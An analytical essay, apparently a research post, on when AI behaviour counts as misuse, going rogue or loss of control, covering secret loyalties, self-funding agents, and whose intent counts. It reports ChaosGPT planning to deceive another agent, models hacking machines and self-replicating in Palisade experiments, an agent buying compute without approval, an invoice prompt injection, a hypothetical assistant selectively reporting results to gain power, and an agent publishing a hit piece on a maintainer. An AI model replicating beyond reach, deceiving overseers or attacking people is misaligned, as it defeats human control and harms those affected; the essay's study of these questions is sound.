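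AIs that have seized a fraction of the world's resources are in much the same position as a warlord who has seized an island. Both took what they control without the consent of the people who lived there or owned it, and those people cannot hold them to account. The power would be just as illegitimate if a human group had used obedient AIs to take the same fraction.

The doomsday cult is a harder case for this view. The cult has no more right than a rogue AI to decide whether everyone lives, so its AI can be considered as dangerous as a rogue one without settling whether it is rogue. But people who stage coups usually want to rule, while the cult wants to kill everyone, so some safeguards against coups would not affect it. For instance, giving several groups access to the best AIs might stop any one group from dominating the others, but it would also give the cult more places to steal an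 AI from.

On this view, the AI that lies to a suspected terrorist matters little, because the lie gives nobody much power. It would be more serious if someone at the developer had worded the specification so that the AI would also lie to inspectors about whom it served. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes secret loyalties from those a developer writes openly into its specification, because critics, customers and governments can object to a loyalty only if they know about it.

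### Reasons to keep the categories apart

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* begins with the natural objection that people have worried about AIs with hidden goals for a decade, so it is unclear why it matters if a person put the goal there. One answer is that investigators would have different suspects. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden loyalties and backdoors, compares four suspects.

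| Suspect | Motive | Way in | Cost of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Geopolitical competition, espionage, sabotage | Hacking, recruiting insiders, compromising suppliers | Diplomatic costs, perhaps sanctions |
| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Direct access to training systems and data | Criminal prosecution |
| Misaligned AI | Goals that emerged in training | Direct access to training systems and data | Retraining, modification or decommissioning |
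| Terrorist | A political agenda, military advantage | Poisoning public datasets | Military retaliation, criminal prosecution |

The threat of prison may deter an engineer but not an AI. The threat of retraining might deter an AI, but only if it wants to keep its goals.

The evidence would be different too. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* says a state could gain a great deal of influence by secretly subverting a widely used American model, while the United States remained largely unaware. The post nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AIs. An attacker would most likely direct an automated AI researcher to install the loyalty, so the request might appear in records of conversations between people and AIs. There are also few people or groups to whom an AI would plausibly be made loyal. An auditor can test whether a model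 treats a particular president or executive differently from comparable people, but cannot list all the goals that might emerge by accident. The post adds that loyalties planted at different companies would be unrelated, so one company's model could check another's, whereas misaligned AIs from different companies might have similar flaws if the companies trained them in similar ways.

Safeguards against a coup cannot rely on the goodwill of the people in charge, because the head of the company or the government may be planning it. 80,000 Hours notes that power-seeking people in authority might remove any safeguards that get in their way. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that companies restrict even executives' access to training, and that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get their testing tools from someone other than those suppliers. An honest executive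 who feared only rogue AI would have less reason to restrict their own access.

These are good reasons to keep separate lists of precautions, and 80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and catastrophic misuse as separate problems. But the problems overlap. *AI Integrity* describes the same route of attack for an insider and a misaligned AI, so a company that lets no human or AI change a training run alone protects itself against both. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* allows for a joint attack by a foreign power, an insider and a misaligned AI. A human coup might also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that anyone who uses AIs to seize a country has to trust them and cannot easily use people to keep them in check.

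## Does someone who releases a power-seeking AI on purpose stay in control of it?

People who deliberately set an AI to seek power usually expect it to keep working for them. If it does, they have misused a tool. But if it no longer does and nobody can stop it, most definitions would count the result as a loss of control, even though somebody chose to start it. Whether deliberate deployment counts as misuse or loss of control therefore depends partly on how much control the deployers still have after the release.

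### Getting what you asked for and being able to stop it

Suppose a man gives an AI agent a bank account and a rented server, and tells it to make as much money as it can. The agent works out that it would earn more with nine copies of itself, so it rents nine more servers under false names to run them. The man intended the goal but not the means. When he finds out, he can switch off the original, but he doesn't know where the copies are.

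A more careful criminal might order the agent to copy itself under false names while he keeps a list of every server and password. He intends both the goal and the means, and he could shut down all the copies in ten minutes. A more reckless criminal might give the same order but throw the list away. He also gets what he intended, but he can't shut the copies down if he later changes his mind.

The reckless criminal may not be in control even while the copies do what he asked, because an agent that runs for years will meet situations its deployer never thought about. A thrown stone can't be called back either, but it makes no decisions in the air. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explains the difficulty with an idea from the economics of contracts. No contract covers every eventuality, so an employer fills the gaps by watching the employee and correcting mistakes. If nobody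 can correct an agent, it fills the gaps with its own judgement, whether or not the deployer likes the results.

Hu and Fangting's paper is mostly design fiction about a technical standard from 2035, but its premise is ordinary. The deployer of an agent that pays its own bills may die or lose the password. The agent then keeps running as before, and no one is left to notice if its behaviour drifts. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral. The deployer can lose control without the agent disobeying anyone, so on Carlsmith's definition the agent has not gone rogue. On the official definitions, whether this counts as loss of control depends on whether anyone else can still switch the agent off.

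### ChaosGPT

The doomsday cult in Carlsmith's example releases "a version of ChaosGPT". ChaosGPT was a real program that a user ran in April 2023 with Auto-GPT, free software that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks. The user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and ran it in a continuous mode that was supposed to keep it going until it succeeded.

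Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes what ChaosGPT did. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, read about a Soviet nuclear bomb from 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract like-minded followers. It then started a second AI agent to help with the research. The second agent replied that it was only interested in peace, so ChaosGPT planned to deceive it into ignoring its programming. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching the web. By the time Vice wrote about it, ChaosGPT had affected the outside world only by posting two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

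ChaosGPT achieved nothing because its plan was crude and it could do little except search and tweet. It ran on GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, so we can infer very little from its failure about what a model from 2026 would do with the same instructions. But a deployer can keep control without taking any care to do so, as this user did. He could close the program at any time, and if he had walked away and left it running, OpenAI could have stopped supplying the model.

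### Agents that pay their own way

Other people have since tried to build agents that depend less on their makers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of independence, each removing a way of stopping the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks at somebody else's expense | Ending the program or withdrawing its passwords |
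| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down the one machine or account it runs on |
| 3 | Set up copies of itself on new machines | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Rewrite its own methods when platforms try to block it | The same, against copies that adapt |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers the combined cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One of the cheapest models they mention costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week, which would have left the agent about $32 for everything else. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. They conclude that there is still limited evidence that agents can support themselves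 for long.

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the Phala Network launched in 2024, tries to breed such agents. Each agent has its own digital wallet and social-media accounts, and issues tokens that people can buy. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent's token holders vote on the character and purpose of its offspring. If the total value of its tokens falls below a set level, the agent "dies" and its remaining money goes to its parent.

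Investors can therefore deprive a Spore.fun agent of money by selling its tokens, but its deployer has less power over it than one might expect. The agents run inside sealed hardware that generates their passwords, and Hu and Fangting explain that nobody, including the deployer, can extract these passwords or sign a payment in the agent's place. They add that running out of money does not permanently shut down an agent on such a system, because anyone can revive it with a small payment, even decades later. Outsiders can still refuse to deal with the agent. For example, websites can delist it, and companies that issue digital currency can freeze its funds.

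In February 2026, the group Conway Research released Automaton, which it describes as a "sovereign AI agent" that copies and improves itself with no human operator. According to the group, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026) lists prediction markets, online shops and cold calls to businesses among the ways Automaton is meant to earn money.

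The word "sovereign" seems premature. A post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX says that automatons reach their language models through Conway's server, which holds all the access keys and charges a fee. If that is right, Conway could cut off every automaton that depends on the server, whether or not its owner agreed. However, COAI Research's *Position* notes that the project is open-source, so somebody could rewrite an automaton to use a different supplier.

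Another report from that month, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026), describes an agent built with OpenClaw, software for running AI agents over long periods. The agent set up a "child" on a rented server and bought it access to a language model from its own cryptocurrency wallet, reportedly without anyone approving the purchase. The company that sold the access called it the first such purchase it had documented. That company could still have cut off the child's access to the model, and the firm that rented out the server could have shut the server down.

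In most of these cases, somebody can still stop the agent, but it may not be the person who released it, because control has partly passed to the companies that supply models, servers and payment services. If an owner can no longer stop his automaton but Conway can stop it within a minute, the owner hasn't caused a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition.

Deployers also differ in how much they want to keep control. Qu and colleagues describe several ways of dividing an agent's income. If all its copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer collects the profits and can hinder the copies by withdrawing the money. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer gets no income and loses that means of control. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Someone planning a coup with secretly loyal AIs has an even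 stronger reason to keep control. People who release an agent as an experiment or out of conviction are the most likely to give up control on purpose, and the doomsday cult is an extreme example.

### Can an AI copy itself beyond reach?

Suppliers can no longer stop an agent once it has its own copy of the model and runs on computers it has broken into. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how close models are to being able to do this. Its tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025.

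These results come from controlled tests, and UK AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row unnoticed. The models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computers, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. UK AISI also points out that the tests are more informative when a model fails, because a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't copy itself, but one that can do them all might still be unable to combine them. Uuk and colleagues found conflicting evidence in the two studies of autonomous replication they reviewed, and rated it "speculative".

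A newer experiment did put the steps together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Palisade Research told models to break into a computer and install a working copy of an AI on it. Excluding attempts the model refused, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse, but it refused more than half, so it succeeded in about 15% overall. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen, a model anyone can download, because they had no access to their own files. Some versions of Qwen copied themselves, and the best of them also succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse.

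We can't simply add these figures to the institute's trend, because the tests differ. Each computer in the newer experiment had one easy weakness and none of a company's usual defences, and the models knew which computer to attack. A real target would also need expensive graphics processors to run the copy. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this happening outside experiments is probably finding machines with such processors that are reachable and poorly defended.

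In one run, Air and colleagues gave a small version of Qwen a single instruction. It copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, and from there its copies spread to Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers could easily end the experiment because they had rented all four machines. Someone who aimed the same program at strangers' computers could not stop it that way. They write that once an agent leaves the computers it started on and begins to replicate, there is "no single off switch".

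Whether such a population of agents would last depends on whether the agents copy themselves faster than defenders remove them (level 3 of the table). If each copy makes another every ten days on average, and defenders take an average of eight days to find and remove a copy, the agents will eventually die out. If defenders take twelve days, the number of agents will probably grow. In the experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite ten days as the time a typical company takes to detect an intruder. These figures heavily favor the agents, but an agent in the wild would also spend much of its time looking for suitable machines, and nobody has measured how long that would take.

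Air and colleagues distinguish an agent that spreads because a person told it to from one that spreads on its own initiative. The second faces more obstacles, since it might first have to steal its own files from its developer. It would also need a motive, and they report that in the institute's tests no model had spontaneously tried to copy itself. Someone who releases an AI on purpose supplies the motive, the files and the first computer. If an AI starts spreading beyond anyone's reach, it therefore seems more likely to have been released on purpose than to have escaped. A definition of loss of control that excludes intended behaviour might miss the first real case.

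### Two worms

People have already released self-copying programs and then been unable to stop them. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. According to the federal appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and designed the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing itself. Morris worried that administrators would block it by faking a "yes", so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven when it got that answer.

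This turned out to be far too often, and copies piled up until computers slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. The court put the cost of dealing with it at each site at between $200 and more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

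Morris meant to release the worm and have it spread, but he did not intend the scale or the damage. His only way of stopping it was to ask thousands of other people to do so, and the worm had blocked his means of reaching them. But experts at several universities soon worked out how to remove it. Even if the worm had been an AI, the episode would probably not meet the Safety Report's definition, because removing the worm was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

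NotPetya, released in June 2017, was meant as an attack from the start. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread automatically through company networks and made computers unusable. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not bring the files back. It spread abroad through companies with offices in Ukraine, crippling the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. In February 2018, the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility. A 2020 American indictment of six Russian intelligence officers put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. The usual estimate of total losses, from the White House, is about $10 billion.

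On Apollo's scale, $10 billion scores about 68, above the threshold for a national-level event. We don't know whether the attackers wanted the damage outside Ukraine or merely didn't care about it. Either way, they seem to have had no way to recall the program. Researchers found that putting a particular file on a computer in advance would stop NotPetya from running there, but this had to be done separately on each computer.

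The two cases show that a person can intend a release, and even intend harm, without being able to limit what follows. They are less helpful for predicting how an agent would behave. A worm follows fixed rules, so once experts understand one copy, they can usually stop the others in the same way. In Air and colleagues' experiment, each copy set itself up a little differently, and a capable agent might change its methods when defenders responded. But the Morris worm could run on many ordinary computers of its day, while the larger version of Qwen takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive processors. For now, these requirements make a spreading agent much easier to notice and limit the number of computers it can run on.

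The biggest difference is that an agent can read a message telling it to stop, while a worm can take new orders only if its author built in a way to receive them. If Morris had released obedient agents, and his message had reached them, they might have shut themselves down. A deployer could keep more control over a million agents than Morris had over his worm, provided the agents could tell the deployer's orders from forgeries and didn't refuse to obey them.

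### When the cult's AI and the general change category

These results help determine when, if ever, the cases of the doomsday cult's AI and the dictator's general would change from deliberate misuse to loss of control, or change category in some other way.

| View | The cult's AI | The AI general |
|---|---|---|
| Intention decides | When it seeks power in a way the cult did not intend | When it ignores the dictator or keeps the army |
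| The possibility of regaining control decides | When neither the cult nor anyone else can stop it at a bearable cost | EU: when the dictator could no longer shut it down. Safety Report: when it refuses, if retaking the army would be extremely costly |
| Degrees | When the damage passes a threshold, if an AI that works as planned counts at all | When its refusal leads to damage above the threshold |
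| Illegitimate power matters most | No change after the release | No change at the refusal, since the invasion was already illegitimate |

Under the official definitions, the moment of release may not matter much to whether control has been lost. If the cult uses a commercial model, the supplier can cut it off, so somebody still controls the AI after its release. If the cult runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the police can seize them. Control ends only when the AI has copies on machines that nobody can find or that are too important to shut down. Even then, the cult's leader might know a password that stops every copy. If he is the only one who knows it, control ends when he dies, even though the AI's behavior doesn't change.

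On Carlsmith's view, the AI doesn't go rogue when the leader dies, because it is still carrying out the cult's plan. If the leader lost his faith and used the password, and the AI ignored it, the AI would have gone rogue because he built it to obey the password, even though it would still be trying to destroy the world as before. If he had built it to ignore any change of heart, its refusal would be what he intended when he released it but the opposite of what he intends now. Carlsmith doesn't specify in his definition which intention counts.

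The general also depends on suppliers for fuel, ammunition and spare parts. If people still control these, the dictator may be able to wait until the tanks stop. The Safety Report would not call the general's refusal a loss of control if the army ran out of fuel within a week and the dictator could then easily regain command of it. If AIs also ran the refineries and factories, and sided with the general, the dictator would not have this option.

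The general could also go further than intended, as both worms did, before anyone asks it to hand back the army. For example, the dictator orders it to conquer one neighbour, and it decides that the quickest way to win is to bomb ports in a third country, which then declares war on him. It would still obey an order to stop, so by the Safety Report's definition he hasn't lost control of it. Whether it has gone rogue depends on whether the order to conquer the neighbour covers bombing the ports, and the dictator may change his answer after the third country declares war.

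## Whose intention counts, and how it can be established

Whether the dictator's order covered bombing the ports depends on what he intended, and he is the only person giving orders. But most AI systems answer to several people who may want different things, and often none of them has thought about the situation the AI ends up in.

### When users, operators and designers disagree

By Carlsmith's definition, an AI has not gone rogue if either its user or its designer intended its power-seeking, even if the other had forbidden it. For example, a user might ask a commercial model to copy itself onto servers he has broken into, disguising the request because the designer's model specification forbids this. If the model complies, it has not gone rogue, because its user intended it to copy itself there.

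The same rule, which may seem too lenient here, also keeps a model from counting as rogue when it obeys its designer rather than its user. If the model had refused, it would have ignored a human instruction, which is one of the behaviours on Carlsmith's list. Hardly anyone would call that refusal rogue, and Carlsmith doesn't have to, because the designer intended it. If a behaviour counted as intended only when both the designer and the user wanted it, a model could count as rogue for refusing to help a burglar.

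The definition doesn't mention operators. The obvious fix is to count them as users. If a bank told its AI to mislead the regulator, the AI would then be doing what somebody intended, whatever the clerk using it thinks. But this doesn't help when an operator is merely careless. For example, a debt-collection firm tells its agent to recover as much money as it can and not to bother the staff with questions. The agent breaks into debtors' email accounts to find out what they own. Nobody at the firm wanted this, so the agent counts as rogue under the definition, even though the firm's instructions made such behavior likely.

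An outsider can also give an AI orders. Suppose somebody hides text in an invoice telling any AI that reads it to create an administrator account and send him the password, and a company's assistant does so. Security engineers call this prompt injection. Neither the company nor the designer intended the assistant to do this, so on a strict reading it has gone rogue. That description seems odd because the assistant was tricked.

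We could avoid this by saying that the outsider is a user too, since he gave the AI a task and it carried it out. A thief who steals a model and types commands into it is presumably its user, and he has no more permission than the outsider. But the thief can tell his model to stop, while the outsider may have no way of reaching the assistant again once it has read the invoice.

Another option is to rank the people whose intentions might count. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command", in which neither users nor the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override OpenAI's firmest rules. If we judged intention this way, a user's wish would not count if someone higher in the chain had ruled it out, and the wishes of people outside the chain would never count.

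| Whose intention counts | A user asks for forbidden copying | A careless firm's agent breaks into email | An outsider hides orders in an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the designer's | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended |
| The designer's or the user's | Intended | Unintended | Unintended, unless the outsider is a user |
| That of the highest-ranking person who has ruled on it | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended |
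| Anyone's | Intended | Unintended | Intended |

Ranking people gives the same verdicts here as considering only the designer's intention, but the two methods differ when the designer has no view. If a user tells his AI to buy shares until he controls his employer, and no rule forbids it, the user's wish decides the case under the ranking.

The careless firm's agent gets the same verdict in every row, whoever's intention we count, because nobody intended the break-ins. To say more about the firm, we need to look at how people can be responsible for something they did not want.

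### Evidence of what the authors intended

In the fourth test case, a model specification implies that the AI should lie about its own safety to a suspected terrorist, but the people who wrote the specification never noticed this. Two sensible rules could together have this result. One forbids the AI to tell a dangerous person about its weaknesses, and the other forbids it to let such a person notice that it is holding something back. When a suspected terrorist asks about its weaknesses, an AI that follows both rules has little choice but to lie.

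The simplest evidence of an intention is an explicit instruction, and US agencies also rely on instructions when they define control incidents by an agent's "uninstructed" actions. In this case, only the suspected terrorist has asked the AI for anything specific, and he wants the truth. Nobody told the AI to lie to him, so the lie is unintended by this test.

The specification's literal wording is a poor guide to intent on its own. By that standard, the lie is intended, but if two other badly worded rules happened to imply that the AI should kill everyone, we would have to say that the authors intended that as well.

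Criminal law in much of the United States makes finer distinctions. A person acts with purpose if he wants a result, and with knowledge if he is practically certain that it will follow. He is reckless if he consciously ignores a serious risk of it, and negligent if he should have noticed the risk but didn't. The authors neither wanted nor foresaw the lie, which rules out purpose and knowledge. Recklessness is less clear, because anyone who writes a long specification knows it will have implications nobody has spotted. Ignoring this seems reckless if the AI is dangerous and the authors hardly checked. They were negligent if a careful author would have seen that the two rules would lead to the lie.

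The debt collectors were reckless if they knew that agents like theirs sometimes broke into accounts, and negligent if they should have known but never considered it. We can use these lower grades to judge how much to blame people, but not whether the AI did what they wanted.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives an exact definition of purpose for AI systems, though many of its examples are about people. Someone intends an outcome of an action if another action would be just as good for them once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to light the fire if he could have the money without it. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if Alice were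 certain to lose her car anyway.

This applies to a company that releases a trading agent knowing that it will take over other people's servers. If the agent makes its money by honest trading and also takes the servers, the seizure is a side effect, and the company resembles Bob. If the agent makes its money by reading rivals' mail on those servers, the company intends the seizure, even if it would rather make the money another way. Ward and colleagues follow earlier work by Ashton in requiring that every step someone believes necessary to a goal count as intended.

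They exclude side effects, even certain ones. Some lawyers would include these as "indirect intent". On that view, the honest trader's seizure of the servers would also be intended, and the agent would not be rogue by Carlsmith's definition. Perversely, if a company suspected that its agent might seize servers, became certain of it through testing and released the agent anyway, the testing would have turned a rogue AI into a non-rogue one.

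Intention also depends on what people believe. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example of a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him with the car. Similarly, authors who never imagined the suspected terrorist did not write their two rules to make the AI lie to him. They would still have wanted the rules for other conversations even if the AI had been certain to lie to him without them.

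| Test | Lying to a suspected terrorist | Trying to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Unintended | Unintended |
| Letter of the specification | Intended | Intended |
| Purpose, as Ward and colleagues define it | Unintended | Unintended |
| Knowledge | Unforeseen | Unforeseen |
| Recklessness or negligence | Perhaps | Almost certainly negligent |
| Counterfactual test | Unclear | Unintended |

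(In both columns, the specification implies the behaviour and the authors never thought of it.)

Most of the tests give a clear answer about the lie, but Carlsmith still finds it hard to say what the authors intended, because "unintended" can include anything they never considered. If a user asks about a sport that somebody invented last week, the authors did not intend the AI's answer, but nobody minds. To separate what they would object to from what they never considered, we have to ask what they would have said if asked.

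### How much reflection to allow

Carlsmith's version of the counterfactual test covers behaviour that users or designers would have strongly rejected after "only a bit of reflection". The result can depend on how long they reflect. A designer asked for a quick opinion might say that of course the AI should lie to a terrorist. After an hour, she might worry that an AI willing to lie about its safety to some people could lie to her too, and say that it should never do so. After a week, she might decide that it should refuse to answer.

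The answer also depends on how we describe the situation. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 conversations in which someone sounds like a terrorist, the person is one of the developer's own testers. An author who is happy for the AI to lie to terrorists may be horrified that it would lie in all 100 conversations. But if the AI can't tell the testers from the terrorist, a rule of lying to terrorists means lying in all 100. The authors have to judge what the AI will do whenever it has a given suspicion, not only what it should do when the suspicion is correct.

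A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments on an earlier version of the essay. That version had raised the idea that a person presumably intends for things to be done in accordance with the values he would have after reflection. The reader replied that this was almost the opposite of what he meant by his own intent. He wants to keep enough money in his bank account to live well. Somebody might eventually convince him, by rational argument, that they would make better use of the money, and he would then endorse giving it away, but he doesn't care about that now. If an AI emptied his account because he would one day have approved, it would have gone against what he wants.

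A good objection to long reflection is that the longer the imaginary authors think, the more we learn about the people they might become rather than what they intended. After enough reflection, they might also approve almost anything, which would help an AI that wanted to justify taking power. But without any reflection, the test gives no answer in situations the authors never imagined, which are the ones we need it for.

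A reasonable compromise is to tell the authors whatever they need to know about the situation while keeping their present preferences fixed. We would explain to the man with the bank account what the AI was about to do, without first trying to change his mind about charity. The compromise works less well when a fact changes what people want. An author who learns how often the AI mistakes testers for terrorists may come to care more about honesty, and it is hard to say whether we have only informed her or also changed her preferences.

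Carlsmith avoids some of these problems by asking only about strong rejection. Any author would reject the AI killing everyone without needing a week to decide, and a week of reflection would not change her mind. Her answer about the lie depends on how long she reflects, so she does not strongly reject it.

### When the authors would disagree

A specification rarely has a single author. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have directly contributed text to its Model Spec, that anyone at the company can propose changes, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. It adds that real consensus is often possible, especially once people have written down the trade-offs precisely, which they won't have done for a situation nobody foresaw.

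If we ask instead what the group would have decided, there may be no answer. Suppose three authors are choosing whether the AI should lie to the suspected terrorist, refuse to answer, or tell the truth. A security officer prefers the options in that order, because she wants above all to keep the man from learning anything. A second author thinks lying is the worst option and prefers refusing to telling the truth. An engineer most wants the AI to tell the truth, but he prefers a convincing lie to a refusal because he thinks a refusal would reveal that there is something to hide.

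The security officer and the engineer prefer lying to refusing, the security officer and the second author prefer refusing to telling the truth, and the second author and the engineer prefer telling the truth to lying. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the three authors voted on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote would always win, so what the group "would have intended" would depend on the order of the votes. This is an instance of Condorcet's paradox.

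Again, the test works best for flagrant behaviour. If every author puts "kill everyone" last, no agenda can rescue it.

### How OpenAI deals with gaps and conflicts

A developer can reduce these problems by stating in advance how its AI should interpret the rules. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that the company's goals sometimes conflict, and that the model should handle these conflicts by following a chain of command, in which every rule and instruction has a level of authority. A hard safety rule prevails over a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be made fun of generally prevails over a default rule against abuse. Truthfulness is also a default, but only an explicit instruction can override it.

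Where its rules leave gaps, OpenAI asks its models to follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking instructions. If it is unclear how a rule applies, the model should look to three goals in the document's preamble. These are to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational damage. The document also contains worked examples of borderline cases and lists of factors to weigh, such as whether an action is reversible. OpenAI compares this to a constitution supplemented by case law, since a written constitution can't anticipate every case.

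OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. A model may therefore use the goals in the preamble only to work out what the rules mean, not to overrule them.

With the suspected terrorist, this approach would start from truthfulness because he hasn't asked for falsehoods. If a higher-ranking rule seemed to require a lie, the model would turn to the preamble. The preamble's goals conflict in this case, so the approach only partly closes the gap. A lie might prevent serious harm if the man is a terrorist, but if he is a government inspector, OpenAI could lose its reputation and possibly more.

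A published specification is also imperfect evidence of what its developer intends. OpenAI says that the public version of its specification is consistent with the behaviour it wants but may omit some details, and that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. When training accidentally teaches a model something inconsistent with the document, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, but may fix it by changing either the behaviour or the document. If OpenAI rewrote the document after an AI lied to an inspector, the new version would show what the company wanted by then, but not what anyone had intended when the AI lied.

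### Persuasion and manipulation

It is often just as hard to say whether an AI has manipulated someone. The natural test has the same form as the counterfactual test of intent: influence is manipulative if the person would have objected to it had she understood how it worked. She would probably object if she discovered that a chatbot had praised her only to keep her talking, but probably not if she discovered that it had changed her mind with accurate statistics.

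We also have to decide when to ask her. If the chatbot has flattered her for a year, she may say she doesn't mind, because the flattery has worked. If we go by what she would have said at the start, she might have objected to honest persuasion too. A smoker who hasn't yet heard the evidence about lung cancer, for example, may not want anyone to talk him out of smoking. The man with the bank account raises the same difficulty, because his present wishes differ from those he might come to have.

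An example from Ward and colleagues suggests a test for manipulation that doesn't require anyone's opinion. We could call a method manipulative if it works only because its target has some weakness. In the example, a program recommends videos to a viewer who likes either comedy or drama, and it scores one point whenever she watches. It can show her the kind she likes or something addictive. She watches in both cases, so the honest method scores no better than the addictive one. A viewer who isn't tempted by addictive videos would still watch the kind she likes but would not watch the addictive ones, so the addictive method counts as manipulative.

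This handles addiction and flattery well, but it needs a list of weaknesses. A charity's photograph of a starving child moves only people who feel pity, and most people do not think of pity as a weakness.

The two problems are also connected, because an AI can change what its designers intend. For example, an AI research assistant that seeks more freedom could spend a year showing its designers only true results, but selecting the ones that make its judgement look best. If this convinces them that it should approve its own security updates, and they write that into its specification, the assistant's new power would count as intended by every test. The designers gave an explicit instruction, it matches the letter of the specification, and they would confirm on reflection that this is what they want.

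Carlsmith can still object if the assistant manipulated its designers, which is on his list of rogue behaviours. But that objection depends on whether a misleading selection of true results counts as manipulation. He expects borderline cases often to matter less, but this one would matter a great deal.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

A case from February 2026 raises nearly all these questions. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change that might make the library faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. The account belonged to an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw. The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes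 the post's opening, which blames the rejection on Shambaugh's decision that AI agents were not welcome, and reports that the post also accused him of "gatekeeping".

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the operator's statement at length. The operator says he gave the agent one main task: "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs" (pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code). He told it to set its own reminders, check for replies and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says that after it told him about the negative reaction to its post, he wrote only "you should act more professional".

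The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before the agent published it. His statement, as reproduced by The Shamblog, includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The line stands between two denials, so he probably left out "not". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports his denials and quotes his apology, which begins with "if".

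He also published SOUL.md, the file that described the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, call things out, and not "stand down" when it was right. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" read "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame. It contained no instruction to do harm and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

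If the statement is true, nobody explicitly instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh. The file's wording supports both sides. The agent certainly called things out, but a personal attack on a volunteer's character is a fair example of being an asshole. The counterfactual test depends on what the operator would have said if he had read a draft. His remark about professionalism suggests that he would have stopped it. But he left the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the outcome of his self-described "social experiment" to end it.

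That would matter for Ward and colleagues' definition too, because it covers people who act for several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself. If the operator ran the agent partly to get useful code and partly to see it cause a stir, and neither reason alone would have led him to run it, then he intended the stir under their definition.

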